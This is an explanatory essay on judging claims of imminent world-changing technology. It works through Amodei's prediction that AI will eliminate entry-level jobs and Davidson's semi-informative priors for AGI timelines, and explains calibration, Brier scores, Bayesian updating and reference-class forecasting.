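# Measured scepticism about claims of imminent, world-altering technology

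## What measured scepticism asks of a reasoner

Measured scepticism is a way of judging bold claims, in particular claims that a new technology is about to change the world. Someone who practises it estimates how probable a claim is from the evidence and the base rate (how often things of that kind have happened before), states that probability, and says in advance what would change it. Engineers, executives and historians have announced world-altering technologies for well over a century. Most of those announcements came early or turned out wrong, so someone who believed them all would usually be mistaken. But some were right, and someone who dismissed them all would be wrong in the few cases where a mistake does the most harm.

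### One prediction and four ways to take it

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. In May 2025 he warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, according to Fortune (2026).

Four hypothetical graduates read the interview on the day it appeared. Anna accepts it, drops her plan to train as a lawyer and tells her friends that the job market is finished. Ben dismisses it because people said the same about the spreadsheet and Amodei sells the product. Carla says nobody can know and declines to hold a view. Dev says, "I'd put it at about 15% by the end of May 2030. I'd raise that to 30% if US unemployment passed 6% with no recession to explain it, and lower it to 5% if unemployment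 were still near 4% at the start of 2029."

Dev is the measured sceptic. His 15% is only an illustration (the arithmetic comes below), and he would still be a measured sceptic at 5% or 40% if he could explain how he got the number. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) sorts the people who argue about AI's future into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", with a strong and a weak variant of each. A strong transformationalist thinks radical change is inevitable, and a weak one thinks it is likely. These categories describe opinions well, but measured scepticism doesn't belong to any one of them, because two people can use the same method and end up on different sides.

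Ben's position is harder to fault than Anna's, since he will usually be right. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong*, a reply to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a security guard in a building that robbers visit once every decade or two. The noises the guard hears are almost always the wind, so he stops checking. If he hears one noise a week, "it's the wind" is right about 999 times in 1,000, but a guard who always assumes it is useless to the owner, who hired him to catch robbers. Ben's rule has the same defect. He would have given the same answer whatever Amodei had said and whatever the evidence for it, so his friends learn nothing from it about this prediction.

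### Why suspending judgement is different

Carla's position has the most distinguished history of the four. Its classic form is Pyrrhonism, an ancient Greek school whose fullest surviving account comes from Sextus Empiricus, a physician and philosopher of the second or third century CE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) lists the three results he thought an inquiry could have. The inquirer finds that the reasons for one side outweigh those for the other, declares that nobody can find out, or finds that the reasons balance so far and keeps looking. Pyrrhonists keep looking (the Greek verb behind "sceptic" means to investigate). Their skill is finding an equally convincing counterargument to any argument. This balance leads them to suspend judgement, and tranquillity follows, somewhat to their surprise.

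For Sextus, suspending judgement requires considering arguments on both sides. Someone who has never thought about entry-level jobs isn't suspending judgement about them, and neither is someone who finds a flaw in Amodei's reasoning and stops there.

Like a Pyrrhonist, a measured sceptic investigates and hears both sides. But when one side seems stronger, the Pyrrhonist looks for more arguments for the weaker side, while the measured sceptic records how large the difference is. Ancient critics objected that people cannot act without beliefs. The sceptics answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) recounts, that they acted on what was plausible, or convincing, or on how things appeared. If some things are more plausible than others, and plausible enough to act on, then the sceptics were already using a rough scale of probability, and the remaining dispute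 is over whether to put numbers on it.

Suspending judgement about a claim is different from giving it a probability of 50%, because a probability limits which other probabilities a person can consistently hold. If Carla gives a 50% chance to unemployment reaching 10%, she cannot also give a 50% chance to its reaching 15%, unless she thinks a peak between the two is impossible. She can suspend judgement on both claims without committing herself to any view about a peak between them.

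### Credence, and how to score it

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Dev's credence in the prediction is 0.15. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether he is a good forecaster, since a 15% event may or may not happen even if his forecast was sound. A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in five of the claims to which she gives 20% should come true.

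A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being very useful. Suppose that four out of twenty claims come true. A forecaster who gives each claim a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't told anyone which four to worry about. Another forecaster gives an 80% chance to five claims, including the four that come true, and 0% to the rest. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are far more useful because they rule out the fifteen claims that can be ignored.

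The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects the difference. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Over the twenty claims, the first forecaster averages 0.16 and the second 0.04.

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance receives a penalty of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 30% receives (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The penalties are far apart even though both forecasters thought the event unlikely. If the event does not happen, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.09. Saying 30% instead of 10% therefore lowers the penalty by 0.32 if the event happens and raises it by 0.08 if it does not, so 30% has the lower expected penalty whenever the true chance is above 20%.

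There is no way to game this by shading the number. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second term reaches its minimum, zero, when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe.

The same formula shows a weakness of the Brier score. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the security guard, who never checks, says 0. His expected penalty is only (0.001)², or one millionth, higher than that of a forecaster who gives the true probability. A good average score on rare events is therefore weak evidence that someone would notice one coming.

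### Changing the number

Credences should move when evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, says how far. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds a reasoner gives the claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

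In July 2026 Fortune reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, had found no material rise in US unemployment from AI. The economist Garicano, in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*, puts the US rate at 4.1%, half a point above its level when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and sees no signs of a job apocalypse so far. This should lower Dev's 15% only a little, because Amodei's window runs to 2030 and a calm labour market at this stage would be no great surprise even if he is right. Suppose this calm had a 70% chance if the prediction is true and a 95% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 0.74, the odds fall from 0.18 to 0.13, and Dev moves from 15% to a little under 12%. The same calm in early 2030 would be much stronger evidence. With chances of 5% and 95%, it would move him below 1%.

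Some news should hardly change a reasoner's estimate. Amodei would probably have repeated his warning in January 2026 whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio for the repetition is close to 1. A dozen articles that retell the Axios interview count as one piece of evidence.

Dev's habit of naming his conditions beforehand makes it harder to claim afterwards that one expected whatever happened. François Chollet, a sceptical AI researcher, built a test called ARC-AGI to measure reasoning that he thought the AI systems of the time lacked. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* recounts that when OpenAI's models reached 75.7% on it, he said he needed to switch his worldview about what AI can do. Because he had built the test before seeing the result, he could not easily explain the result away.

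### Taking a prediction apart

Amodei's sentence sounds like one claim and contains several. They come apart into four pieces:

- Capability: AI systems can do most of the work that employers now give to junior lawyers, analysts and consultants.
- Adoption: employers put those systems to work on that scale.
- Effect: the jobs disappear and unemployment rises to 10% or more.
- Date: all of this happens by the end of May 2030.

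The date differs from the other parts of the claim because it applies to each of them. The possibility that AI can do this work should get a different probability from the possibility that it can do so early enough for firms to reorganise around it before mid-2030.

Suppose that Dev gives capability in time a probability of 0.6. If the capability arrives, he gives adoption 0.5. If both happen, he gives the effect 0.5. The prediction needs all of them, so he multiplies:

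0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

A reader who finds each of the three steps at least as likely as not may be surprised that the chance of all three happening is only about one in seven. Multiplying their probabilities of 60%, 50% and 50% gives 15%.

People who argue about predictions of this kind often disagree about one factor. 76.ru's *Нас пока только пугают или революция уже началась?* (2026) is a Russian news article in which experts respond to Amodei's forecast. One of them, Alexei Zakharov, founder of the recruitment site SuperJob, accepts nearly all of the capability claim, saying that AI tools could technically replace most junior staff within a year and a half. He disputes the pace of adoption, since companies, regulators and laws would all have to change first. The economist Said Gafurov doubts a later step, from adoption to job cuts. An employer who has adopted the technology can cut staff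 or can keep the junior employee and assign harder tasks, and the technology doesn't determine which. Ekaterina Agaeva, who runs another job site, adds that firms that stop hiring beginners will run short of experienced people a few years later. All three could find a demonstration of a new model astonishing and still change their forecasts very little.

They would be right to. If Dev became certain of capability tomorrow, his total would rise only from 15% to 25%, because the other two factors would still limit it. Most public excitement about AI concerns capability. Evidence on hiring and on how firms reorganise arrives more slowly and is duller to read, but it matters at least as much for this prediction.

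The multiplication can give an estimate that is too high or too low. Each probability after the first must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If adoption is impossible without capability, Dev's overall probability is 0.3 for adoption and 0.15 for the effect. Someone who multiplies 0.6 by 0.3 by 0.15 gets under 3%, because they count the same doubts two or three times. Splitting the forecast into too many steps can also make the estimate too low. Ten steps at a cautious-sounding 80% each come to 11%, and almost any event looks improbable if its critic lists enough steps. The effect might also happen without the capability, if firms stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to replace them. If Dev gives that a 5% chance in the 40% of cases where the capability doesn't arrive, he should add two points, for a total of 17%.

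### Claims that nobody can score

These methods don't work on a claim that can't turn out to be false. Garicano quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, as saying in 2023 that jobs "are definitely going to go away, full stop". Altman didn't say which jobs, how many or by when. His statement would be true if a single typing pool closed in 2060, and even 4% unemployment that year wouldn't refute it, because the losses could still come later.

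Adding a date isn't enough to make a claim testable either. Fisher and Severini relate that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. That year has passed, and there is still no way to judge the forecast, because an admirer can cite AI in its favour and a critic can cite technologies that have changed less, such as plumbing.

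Amodei's prediction is much better than these because it includes quantities and a time window, but it is worded with "could", so it would not be proved false if the outcome never happened. "Entry-level" and "wipe out" also need definitions before anyone can count the jobs lost. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reports that Anthropic has more recently outlined how the US job market might change under three levels of AI disruption. Such scenarios are useful for planning, but they are not a forecast until someone attaches a probability to each.

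A reasoner can fix this by rewriting Amodei's claim so that a stranger could judge whether it came true. One version is "The official US unemployment rate will be 10% or higher in at least one month before June 2030." This version omits the half of the claim about entry-level jobs. It could also come true for reasons unrelated to AI; a pandemic, for example, pushed the rate above 14% in April 2020. A careful forecaster would score two or three such statements and admit that together they only approximate what Amodei meant.

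Moderate language can still hide disagreement. The Centre for Future Generations concludes that some scepticism about AI has merit but that many dismissals underestimate its potential for "transformative impact within years rather than decades". That may well be right, but people who put the chance of such an impact at 20% and at 90% could both accept this conclusion, and they ought to notice how much their estimates differ.

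### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Vague words do the most harm when a reader can take them as reassurance. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen considered the fear that advanced AI might destroy humanity. He argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era foresaw what it would bring, and that people can forecast a radical technology's short-term results imperfectly but are no good at forecasting its long-term ones. He therefore favoured "radical agnosticism" about AI catastrophe, in which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He considered extinction a distant possibility like all the others, and said that being able to rank it alongside them "should not impress you very much". He concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

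Scott Alexander (2023) named Cowen's argument the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who knows nothing about the outcome can't know that it will be good. Alexander then tried three alternatives, looking for a better argument that Cowen might have meant.

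Cowen may have meant that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so the chance is very low until someone makes a strong case. Alexander responds by asking the reader to picture an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. There is no track record of such ships to reassure anyone, and for AI each side can pick the set of past cases that suits it. Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is one of a great many possible futures and so gets a small share of the probability. But that share depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or uranium traders, and one can push the chance of a hostile visitor as low as one likes by inventing more harmless ones, even though nothing about the ship has changed. Or Cowen may have meant that an unproven danger should be treated as having zero probability. Alexander replies with an example from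 the early weeks of the coronavirus, when doctors took the lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason to relax.

The second of these replies seems the most damaging. Extinction includes every scenario that ends that way, so it can be much more likely than any one of them. If there are a hundred equally likely futures, each has a 1% chance, and if twenty of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 20%.

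Alexander also criticised the phrase "distant possibility" because it could mean 33%, his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, or 5–10%, roughly what he took the median AI researcher to think, or 1%. Without a number, an author can use the phrase to mean "not zero" when a critic accuses them of arrogance and "don't worry" the rest of the time.

Cowen's argument is stronger than the name of the fallacy suggests. He expected great upheavals and a large absolute amount of harm. His case for going ahead rests mostly on the premise that the long calm Americans had lived through was ending anyway, so "no radical uncertainty" was not an option. If the future is radically uncertain with or without AI, that uncertainty is no reason to reject AI, and he thought AI had more to offer, including help against other dangers and an American lead over China. He also supported work on alignment,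 the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it. Pessimists should take seriously his psychological point that destruction is easier to describe than a functioning future, so people who reason at length from a blank page will tend to drift towards doom whatever the truth is. That is a good reason to lower somewhat any estimate of the risk reached that way. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), his complaint has become an ordinary one about burden of proof, that the worriers need a more convincing case.

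The charge still applies to part of the essay, because Cowen was more agnostic about AI's bad outcomes than about its good ones. He expected the good to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of long-range forecast about a radical technology that he said no one could make. A Pyrrhonist would have balanced that forecast with an equal argument for the other side and would not have taken the plunge.

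Alexander's alternative also has gaps. He says that total uncertainty about a statement means 50%, and gives the nonsense question of whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" as an example. That works for a single question in which every word is unknown, but it can't be a general rule, for the same reason that Carla's answer of 50% for both 10% and 15% unemployment failed. He says he has thought a lot about the matter on which he gives 33%, but in that essay he neither derives the figure nor says what would change it. He does state a credence that others can criticise, which Cowen did not, but measured scepticism also requires showing the reasoning behind it.

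### From "it cannot be ruled out" to "it is likely"

The same mistake happens in the other direction when somebody shows that a dramatic outcome is possible, critics fail to prove it impossible, and people start to discuss it as the thing that will happen. "Cannot be ruled out" means only that the probability is above zero. Mass unemployment from AI by 2030 cannot be ruled out, but neither can an AI crash that leaves the job market much as it was, or a boom that creates more junior posts than it destroys. These outcomes exclude one another, so at most one of them can be more likely than not.

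Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity (a point past which machine intelligence makes the future unrecognisable), took this step in an unusually bold form. According to Fisher and Severini, he held in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than any process that might produce it, and that the process could not yet be predicted and did not matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later added two conditions that Vinge had left out. Present trends would have to continue, and superintelligence would have to be feasible. Bostrom thought both were likely but neither was guaranteed, so a reasoner can estimate a probability for each and multiply them.

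A subtler version affects people who do use numbers. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, observed that people who study existential risks tend to worry more about the ones that are harder to analyse. He allowed that it can be reasonable to put the chance at something like 10% on first hearing of such a risk. If that estimate is well calibrated and someone then settles the question completely, nine times in ten the danger will turn out not to be real and the estimate will drop to nearly zero. Risks that researchers manage to understand will therefore mostly fall down the list, while those that are too hard to study stay at 10% and end up near the top. A risk may rank high because little is known about it, though that isn't evidence that it is safe. Whether a 10% chance of catastrophe justifies action is also a separate question from whether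 the catastrophe is likely.

Journalism speeds up the shift from possibility to certainty. The 76.ru article begins by accurately reporting Amodei's warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs may disappear within one to five years. A few lines later, it describes him as having passed sentence on a whole generation of graduates, who have the diploma and the new suit but find that AI has already taken the job.

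## Starting from a base rate

Dev reached his 15% by breaking Amodei's prediction into steps and judging each one. This is an inside view, a forecast based on the mechanism, plans and details of the case at hand. He could instead have started with an outside view, a forecast based only on similar past cases. The official US unemployment rate reached 10% in three of the fifteen five-year periods between 1950 and 2024 (in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020), which gives a base rate of 20% per period.

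The 20% is not an answer to the question Amodei raised, because recessions caused two of those peaks and a pandemic caused the third. If Dev counted only the periods in which automation drove unemployment to 10%, he would find none in fifteen, but it would be rash to conclude that the chance is zero. Anyone who wants a base rate for a new technology faces both problems. They have to choose which past cases to count, and the event in question has usually never happened.

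### Curricula and railways

The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), they argued that forecasters focus on what they know about the case in front of them and give too little weight to how similar cases turned out. They proposed that forecasters first choose a reference class, a set of past cases to compare with the new one, and find the spread of results in it. Forecasters should then take the expert's own estimate and move it towards the class average. The worse such estimates had predicted outcomes in the past, the further they should move it.

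Kahneman and Dan Lovallo introduced the terms "inside view" and "outside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), using an example from Kahneman's own experience. He had been on a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. When the members each wrote down how much longer they needed, their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said about 40% had given up. He could not think of any that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten, and he rated the present team slightly below average. He had known all this when he made his own estimate, which was as short as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

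The team's plans were sensible. But a plan lists the steps that have to happen and leaves out illnesses, divorces and officials who lose interest, because no one can predict which of these will happen. The record of other teams already includes such delays.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the outside view into a routine he calls reference class forecasting. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the forecast and final costs of 258 transport projects in twenty countries. Nine in ten had cost more than planned, and the rail projects had cost 45% more on average. Under guidance he helped write for the British government in 2004, a planner who would accept a one-in-five risk of overspending on a railway should add 57% to the estimate, so a £100 million line goes into the budget at £157 million. The correction is the same whether past estimates were low because engineers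 are optimists or because low figures win approval.

Flyvbjerg had dozens of finished railways to work from. Nobody has a list of finished AGIs.

### Sixty-four years without success

If nobody has ever built a technology, the only direct record is a run of failures. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) worked out how much a forecaster can learn from such a run about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagines someone isolated since 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year, this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI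 arriving by the end of 2036.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a similar question: how likely is the sun to rise tomorrow, if all you know is that it has risen on each of N days? Three sunrises in three days hardly justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace treated the unknown daily chance as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and derived a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next day. You get the same result by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of sunrises. Dev can apply this method, known as the rule of succession, to his fifteen periods without mass unemployment from automation. Adding one imaginary period with mass unemployment and one without gives him one case in seventeen, or about 6%.

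By the end of 2020, the hermit had counted 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

That is too high because the rule starts with implausible odds. In 1956, before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is too optimistic for an ambitious research project. The answer also depends on the hermit's arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it is 99%.

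### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but changes the starting point. He sets the chance of AGI in the first year at 1/X instead of 50%, and calls this the first-trial probability. The hermit now starts with X imaginary observations, one of which is a success, and each real year without AGI adds a failure. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(X + n), and the chance of another failure is (X + n − 1)/(X + n).

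The chance of m more failures in a row is a product of m such fractions:

(X + n − 1)/(X + n) × (X + n)/(X + n + 1) × … × (X + n + m − 2)/(X + n + m − 1).

Every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, so the product shrinks to (X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives

chance of success within m years = m/(X + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. With n = 64 and m = 16, the formula then gives 16/81, the 20% above. Davidson's central choice is X = 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%. With that value, the hermit in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 25% within 100 years and 50% within 299 years.

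The repair also solves the slicing problem, as long as the hermit chooses X by estimating the chance of success over a fixed period. Suppose he estimates a 10% chance in the first twenty years. That requires X = 181 with yearly attempts and X = 2,161 with monthly attempts. The chance of AGI between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036 is then 16/260 in the yearly version and 192/3,120 in the monthly one, both of which equal about 6.2%.

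The first-trial probability in Davidson's model is easy to confuse with the resulting chance by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful illustrated guide, gives 4% as his best guess for the first-trial probability. In his report, the first-trial probability is 1/300, and 4% is the resulting chance by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have raised that chance to about 15%.

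The number of imaginary successes controls how fast failures lower the estimate. The formula assumes one. With half a success, and half as many imaginary failures, each real failure counts double, and the 4.2% falls to 3.6%. Davidson chose the range between a half and one by testing how different values affect someone who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees fifty failed years. With a tenth of a success, the chance drops to 1/600, which he finds far too large a reaction to fifty failures that were not very surprising. With ten successes, it drops only to 1/105.

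### The same sum in 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI in Davidson's sense, n is 70 and ten years remain until the end of 2036. With X = 300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. Laplace's version gives 10/81, or 12%.

The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes almost entirely from the shorter window. If the hermit looks sixteen years ahead again, to the end of 2042, the chance is 16/385, which still rounds to 4.2%. Six more failures have lowered the chance for the following year only from 1/364 to 1/370.

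Davidson's figures date from 2021 and are only a prior, not a forecast for someone who reads the news. The hermit doesn't know what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving or what their builders expect. Davidson lists this as a weakness of the method, since many people regard this information as the most important evidence there is. Evidence ten times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't would raise a prior of 2.6% to 21%.

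### Counting effort instead of years

The calculations so far count every year equally, whether fifty people worked on AI that year or fifty thousand. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of an attempt. In one, an attempt is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much research AGI needs. Counting every doubling equally reflects that uncertainty better than counting every extra researcher equally.

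The effect depends on how fast the field grows. The number of US researchers grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson takes that as normal. For AI he uses 11%, based on the growth in published papers. At these rates, each calendar year of AI research contains about as many attempts as two and a half ordinary years. The 64 failed years count as about 159, which lowers the estimate, but the 16 years to come count as about 40, which raises it by more. The formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years.

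Under the other definition, an attempt is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson's central estimate is then 15%. It depends on guesses about future spending, which could have been too low or too high. He assumed that the computation for the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million at the low end and $100 billion at the high end. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending seems to have passed the low assumption within a couple of years. The 15% also depends on versions of the calculation that count attempts only from when enough computing power to run something like a human brain became affordable, which leaves out most of the failures.

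Davidson's range is wide under each definition of a trial: 1.5% to 9% for calendar years, 2% to 15% for researcher-years and 2% to 22% for computation. Combining a high first-trial probability with a start in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the top of the computation range to 28%.

To get one figure, he gives the three definitions a weight of 30% each and reserves 10% for AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights for the failure to develop AGI so far, so that versions that had confidently expected it before 2020 lose some of their weight. He illustrates this step with a button that has either an 80% or a 1% chance of making a pop on each press, as decided beforehand by a coin toss. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the 1% setting becomes much more likely, and the chance of a pop on the second press drops to about 14%.

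After that adjustment, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI is about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure ranges from 1% with cautious choices throughout to 18% with aggressive ones. He put it at 4.6% for someone who, in 2021, felt able to rule out AGI before the end of 2025.

### Why the failures count for so little

Many sceptics argue that thinking machines are unlikely soon because people have been trying to build them since the 1950s without success. Davidson thinks this record is weak evidence, and gives the example of a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she arrived thinking there was an even chance of rain each day, her estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/12. If she arrived thinking that it rains one day in fifty, her estimate falls only from 1/50 to 1/60, because she expected ten dry days.

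The hermit with X = 300 is in the same position as the second traveller. In 1956 that hermit would have put the chance of 64 straight failures at 82%, so seeing them lowers the hermit's estimate of the yearly chance by less than a fifth. With Laplace's X = 2, the same run had a 1 in 65 chance, and seeing it lowers the estimate from 1/2 to 1/66.

The failure to build AGI so far limits how high an estimate can be. Counting calendar years gives at most a 20% chance of AGI in the sixteen years after 2020, however likely success seemed in 1956. That failure gives much less support for a very low estimate. According to Davidson, a figure well below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

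A sceptic may set X at 1,000, which gives a probability of 1.5% by 2036, and nothing in the record so far counts heavily against that value. Davidson's argument is useful because it traces the sceptic's low estimate to the choice of 1,000, which the sceptic then has to defend. But Davidson has to defend his 300 as well, and he calls his own arguments for it fairly weak.

He also draws a lesson about the popular rule of thumb that something which has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. This is Laplace's rule with time as the trial, and it fails whenever people had good reason from the start to expect the thing to last a long time. For example, a building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month.

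### One technology in several classes

The choice of X is where the reference class comes in. If a fraction q of the cases in a class succeed within m years, setting the formula equal to q with n = 0 gives

X = 1 + m(1 − q)/q.

A class in which a quarter of the projects succeed within a hundred years therefore has an X of 301. The table below shows three of the classes Davidson compares with AGI. He has two readings of the first. The last two columns apply the formula to each X, counting calendar years.

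| Reference class | What its record suggests | First-trial probability | By end of 2036, from end of 2020 | By end of 2036, from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build (optimistic reading) | 50% within 50 years | 1/50 | 12% | 8% |
| The same class (conservative reading) | 25% within 100 years | 1/300 | 4% | 3% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history, which sets an upper limit | below 1/130 | below 8% | below 5% |
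| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 solved per year | 1/170 | 6% | 4% |

The classes agree surprisingly well for such different material. The widest gap in the table is between two readings of the same class. Davidson's evidence for that class includes a list of eleven projects with a median duration of 75 years. The list includes only successes, so it cannot show how often such projects succeed. Kahneman's expert could say that 40% of curriculum teams had given up, but nobody has a comparable count for scientific fields, so Davidson lowers the figure by judgement.

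The data are also better for the less relevant reference classes. Mathematical conjectures have the best records, but Davidson considers them the least like AGI, and the class he finds most relevant has the vaguest boundary.

A sceptic can get a much lower probability by choosing a different reference class. They could argue that people have been trying to save themselves work since antiquity and that AGI would complete that effort, so the count of failures should begin in 5000 BC. With X = 300, this puts the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 0.2%. Davidson objects that a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a year does now. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability rises to about 3%.

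The philosopher Alan Hájek, a reviewer of Davidson's report, argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every theory of probability faces this difficulty. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the class of smokers, the class of runners and many others, each with its own death rate. Someone who defines probability as a frequency has to say in which class, and someone who defines it as a degree of belief still has to say which frequencies should guide that belief. Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. It may be possible to give a reasonable probability that a technology arrives within a century, given that a scientific field has made it a central goal, even if it is not possible to give one without any such condition.

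The traditional advice is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. This works well for rail costs, but the narrowest class for AGI has one member and no statistics. Broader classes have more data, but about things that are less like AGI.

### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

Davidson's assumption of a constant chance of success per attempt has drawn harsher criticism than his choice of classes. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader calls it "obvious nonsense", arguing that the earliest attempts at any particular invention had practically no chance until the prerequisites fell into place and success became nearly inevitable. Another commenter answers with Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant fibres as filaments for his electric lamp, each about as likely to work as the one before. The critic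 replies that inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on electric light for centuries and got nowhere, and that dozens of working lamp designs preceded Edison's. Edison's equal trials cover only the last stage of the lamp's development. If so, a "first trial" has no clear date, and its probability is no guide to the chances of later trials.

Davidson accepts that AGI was never going to arrive in 1957. He built other versions of the model in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, while keeping the chance of success over the first hundred years the same. These versions cut the chance in the early years to almost zero and shift that probability to later years, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred.

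This seems a good answer to the complaint about dates. On this reading, 1/300 is shorthand for a judgement about the first century, and the hermit needn't believe anything specific about 1957. But the answer works only because the hermit has no idea how many breakthroughs are still missing. Davidson also considers someone who knows that three independent breakthroughs are needed. If all three are still missing after 64 years, and each started with Laplace's generous 50%, the chance of getting all three by 2036 is 0.8% instead of 20%. A sceptic who can name three such breakthroughs, and can show that progress on one would not help with the others, has a good reason to go far below the base rate, though this is an inside view and needs its own evidence.

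### Objections to a single number

Davidson averages many versions of his model into one probability. One of his academic reviewers objected that an average hides how much the forecaster knows. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of probability measures with a weight on each. The reviewer also suspected that ten clever people would quickly think of factors the model omits, such as a government hostile to AI research or a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.

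In his answer he agreed that the model probably misses some such factors, and said he had wanted to start with the simplest version. He also gave an example in which the average is not enough. In it, five views have equal weight, and AGI is near according to only one of them. Investing in safety research has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing has a payoff of 1 in either case. The expected payoff is 3/5 from investing and 1 from not investing, so someone who maximises expected value does not invest. Someone who wants to minimise the largest possible regret does invest, because not investing loses 2 if AGI is near, while investing loses only 1 if it is far off.

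A forecaster who reports only the averaged 20% leaves out information that the more cautious person needs. The forecaster can instead publish the average alongside the five views, much as Davidson does with his low, central and high cases. Another review convincingly pointed out that a draft's headline figure of 7.3% was too precise given the vagueness behind it.

### How far the outside view stretches

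In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the term "outside view". Kahneman and Flyvbjerg had used it to mean comparison with a reference class, but Kokotajlo complained that people were also using it for extending a trend line, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for their own biases and distrusting anything that sounds weird. Some of these are good habits, but the evidence for reference classes doesn't automatically support the other methods. Someone who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" may be presenting a hunch as if the evidence from 258 transport projects supported it. Kokotajlo advised people to drop the term and name the method they are using.

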